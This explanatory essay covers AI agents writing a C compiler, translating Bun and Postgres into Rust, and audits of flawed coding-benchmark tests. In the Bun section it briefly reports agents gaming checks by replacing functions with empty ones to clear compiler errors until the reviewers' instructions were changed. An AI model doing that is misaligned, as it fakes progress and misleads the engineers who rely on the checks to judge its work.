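A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C. They had no internet access and used no outside code except Rust's standard library. They produced 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It also compiles SQLite and FFmpeg and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

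Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again, with no agent in charge. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because he found that the model would solve the wrong problem unless they were nearly perfect. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake.

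This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. The Linux kernel was a single enormous test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so sixteen were no more use than one. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a long-established C compiler:

1. The agent compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
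2. It starts the resulting kernel. If the kernel works, the selected files are not the problem.
3. If the kernel fails, the agent compiles some of the selected files with GCC instead and tries again.

A kernel that won't start shows only that something is wrong somewhere in 100,000 lines of compiler. With GCC as a reference, the agents could find out which file had gone wrong, and each could work on a different bug. If one file out of 1,000 is at fault, halving the set of suspect files each time finds it in about ten builds. Some files failed only in pairs, and finding those took another method.

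Several faults remained. The compiler has to produce some 16-bit code to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, but this code took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini wrote that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and corrections kept breaking things that had worked.

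The project's history suggests that this was the limit of one model. Carlini had given the same task to each Claude 4 model. The early Opus 4 versions barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large program, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that compiled Linux.

It is not known whether a later model could write the missing 16-bit part. The E2E-SWE scores showed that later models are much better at building programs from a specification. But Carlini describes additions breaking existing features, which is close to what SlopCodeBench measures, and scores on that benchmark have risen slowly.

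### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and the model.

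Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust. Up to 64 agents then translated 1,448 files one by one. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and looked only for faults. Next, agents worked through some 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they removed errors by replacing functions with empty ones, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

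The last stage depended on Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it works whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, then merged the new version once every test passed on six platforms. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

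The Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In one trial, the Zig version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory after building the same project 2,000 times, while the Rust version was using 0.6. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found its version number in his own copy.

The translation also introduced 19 known faults that the million checks had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

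```
assert(add_to_reload_list(file))          // Zig: always adds the file
debug_assert!(add_to_reload_list(file))   // Rust: skipped in release builds
```

The file was on the list in developers' test builds but not in the version users run, so some pages stopped updating properly. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more than that.

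### Four attempts at Postgres

With Bun, the team that owned the program translated it. Michael Malis and Jason Seibel instead translated someone else's, the database Postgres, from C into Rust. Malis, in *Postgres in Rust*, recounts four attempts at this version, called pgrust:

| Attempt | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents add one feature at a time to a new design | 96% of Postgres's tests, then no further progress |
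| 2 | c2rust, an ordinary translation program | 100%, but 5.3 million lines that are very hard to change |
| 3 | Agents rewrite that output part by part | About 10,000 mismatches between the parts |
| 4 | The same, with connections checked from the start | 100%, but about eight times slower than Postgres |

The first attempt reached 96% in about four weeks. The rest depended on the planner, 50,000 lines of code that choose the fastest way to answer a query. For a simple request, such as the names of all users over 30, Postgres plans one step that scans the table, filters it and picks the column. The agents had designed three separate steps. Both designs can find the same names, but much of the surrounding code has to be written for one or the other, and the two planners differed in dozens of ways like this.

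In the third attempt, agents translated the same C type as a reference to data in some files and as a number in others. Each part compiled by itself, but the parts didn't fit together, and even Fable couldn't repair them. The four attempts cost about $100,000 in total.

The second row shows that a perfect score on these tests doesn't require any knowledge of databases. A conventional translation program got one because Postgres's source code already contained the right behaviour. The fourth attempt's achievement was to make the code readable while keeping that behaviour.

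Malis let AI agents read PostgreSQL's source code from the start of the first attempt to rewrite the database in Rust. That attempt failed because the agents departed from the original's structure. Feng's *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* concludes that writing the database independently failed and translating it worked, but the agents had the original as a reference in both attempts, and the models and tools improved in between.

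Feng, who runs a Postgres distribution, also checked whether the test results were genuine. He had Claude compare 18 of the test files with the official ones, and all matched. However, the public test run executes one test program at a time and turns off the setting that forces data onto the disk, so it shows little about how the database behaves when many people use it at once or the power fails.

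A database that passes 46,066 test queries can also still have rare faults. If those queries were a random sample of what users send, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one query in 15,000 fails. A database handling a thousand queries a second could then give a wrong answer every 15 seconds. Ordinary queries probably fail less often than that because the tests concentrate on unusual features, but the tests can't show how much less often.

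The testing also found bugs in Postgres itself. Luu lists several, including an overflow in money values, wrong results from some searches of structured data, and memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries. A new program that copied Postgres perfectly would have these bugs too. When a new program and its reference disagree, the reference may be wrong, so someone has to decide between them by a higher standard, such as the rules of arithmetic.

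The three projects inherited different things:

| Project | What already existed | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Test suites, GCC for comparison, Carlini's outline of the design | All 100,000 lines of the compiler |
| Bun in Rust | The Zig source code and its structure, C and C++ libraries, over a million checks | The Rust version, bug fixes and further automatic tests |
| pgrust | Postgres's source code and structure, over 46,000 test queries | The Rust version and new connections between its parts |

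The compiler contains the most new work of the three, though Opus had probably seen the source code of several C compilers in training. Like the compiler's agents, the agents that rebuilt Next.js as vinext had thorough tests and an existing program to match.

Malis has since spent another $200,000 on a fifth version of pgrust with redesigned components. He says it is over 50% faster than Postgres on transactions, but he hadn't released it when he made the claim. If he is right, the agents wrote a program that is faster than the reference. A computer can measure speed, but the agents still relied on Postgres to define a correct answer.

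### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can make a model seem to have reached a limit. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to Python projects, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

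Just over a third of the 138 tasks had tests that were too narrow. One task was to show type information in a diagram, but its tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad. In one of these, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked fixes for three.

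The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The tests may therefore have caused much of the apparent levelling-off.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks, but withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, covering the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). According to Ding and colleagues, a separate audit of SWE-bench Pro found that its tests had rejected reasonable solutions in 24.0% of 789 attempts.

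These figures seem to conflict with the best score on the benchmark, 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks were broken and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work, so a flawed benchmark can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it. Models may also have remembered details that the descriptions left out. In the first audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the release notes of Django, a Python web framework. The tests required that parameter, but the task never mentioned it.

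Both benchmarks took their tests from pull requests. Programmers write these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution, and can settle anything unclear by talking to each other. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check them or recalculate old scores. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results.

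### Repairing a specification

Ding and colleagues tried to prevent these problems in E2E-SWE. For each task, an engineer and a model wrote new tests based on an existing project, then a specification to match. Every behaviour in the specification also had to have a test. Several rounds of review followed:

1. One agent read the tests and the original project, but not the specification, and checked that the tests covered the important features without dictating the internal design.
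2. Another read the specification and the tests, but not the original project, and looked for requirements that nobody could have known about.
3. Coding agents attempted the task. A reviewer examined each failed test and decided whether the program or the task was at fault.
4. An agent corrected the specification or the tests.

The third step is useful because a writer who knows the original program can easily leave out something that seems obvious. An agent building from the specification alone is likely to run into the omission.

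Ding and colleagues then audited 744 attempts by four models. The judge, Claude Opus 5, attributed at least one failure in 29 attempts (3.9%) to the task. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes. These figures are approximate because Opus 5 was also one of the four models audited, and it can miss a requirement that follows from several distant passages. But they are far below the shares that OpenAI found in benchmarks built from pull requests.

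Agents did most of this work, which suggests that they can both follow and maintain a standard. But engineers made the difficult decisions, and the original projects provided working code to test each task against. OpenAI's second audit is less encouraging about agents working alone. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

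### Can models write their own checks?

Models can already produce several kinds of checks that need no reference program. One is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Since the translation, Sumner and his colleagues have kept fuzzers running on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 corrections, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

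Another kind of check tests a rule that must hold for every input. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. An agent can test this on millions of files without knowing each file's correct compressed form. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also passes, so the agent also needs a rule about the compressed file's size.

A mathematical proof covers every possible input, and a computer can check each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The difficulty so far has been the amount of work required. Feng notes that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took around 20 person-years. At the same rate, the 1.8 million lines of pgrust would take 3,600 person-years. Models might reduce this work enormously, as they have for writing code.

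A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification. If juniors may not play after 18:00, an agent could prove that no junior's booking starts at or after 18:00, but the program could still let a junior book from 17:30 to 18:30.

Tests that a model writes for itself have a similar weakness. Suppose a model misreads 2% of requirements and an application has 38 requirements. If the same misreadings go into its tests, the tests catch none of them, and 46% of applications are correct. If a second reader also misreads 2%, but independently, both misread only one requirement in 2,500. Comparing the two readings could raise the share of correct applications to 98%, provided someone settles each disagreement correctly.

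Two copies of one model probably fall in between. Sumner's reviewers had a separate context and didn't see the author's reasoning, which should make their mistakes less like the author's, but they had the same training. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help more.

Luu finds that models' ability to implement software is growing faster than their ability to check it without close guidance. His evidence is informal, and he deliberately moves on to harder projects as models improve. But his finding fits the compiler and the two translations, in which people spent much of their time improving the checks.

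### Products with no reference

All these methods compare a program with something that already exists, even if it is only a general rule. For a new product, someone first has to find out what its users want. Willison (2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the C compiler. Lattner, who created the Swift language, argues that AI is automating implementation and translation, so the design and long-term care of software matter more.

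To measure how much a standard helps, researchers could have one model build the same applications once with a reference program, once with a full specification, and once with only a user to question, then grade all the results with the same hidden tests. The earlier comparison of E2E-SWE with ProgramBench covers only the first two conditions, and only roughly, but it suggests that a reference program is not enough if the agent has to discover the program's behaviour by trial. The agents that translated Bun and Postgres could read the original source code.

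Neither benchmark covers the third case. Ding and colleagues divide software development into two stages. A person and a model first turn a project's goals into a specification, and an agent then builds the software from it. E2E-SWE tests only the second stage, so a model could score 100% and still build the wrong booking system for the club if nobody had written down what the members needed.

This reliance on people is likely to last, because only people know facts such as the club's view of double bookings. But human developers also have to ask about these facts, and a model can ask too, so the reliance doesn't keep models below the level of good programmers. Because small web applications now cost little to generate, an agent could also build two versions and let members try both, which would help those who can't say what they want until they see it.

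Feng points out that decades of mailing lists record the reasons for many of Postgres's design decisions, and suggests having models turn those discussions into tests. He attributes the rest of what people know to experienced reviewers who can recognise a dangerous change. A model would have to learn this skill from the reviewers' comments or from its own failures.

The more serious difficulty may be in training. A test suite can score thousands of attempts a day for reinforcement learning. A club, however, might need a whole season to discover that the rules in its booking application had driven members away, and that would provide only one result. Models may therefore improve more slowly at deciding what to build than at building it, unless developers find faster ways to measure whether an application suits its users.
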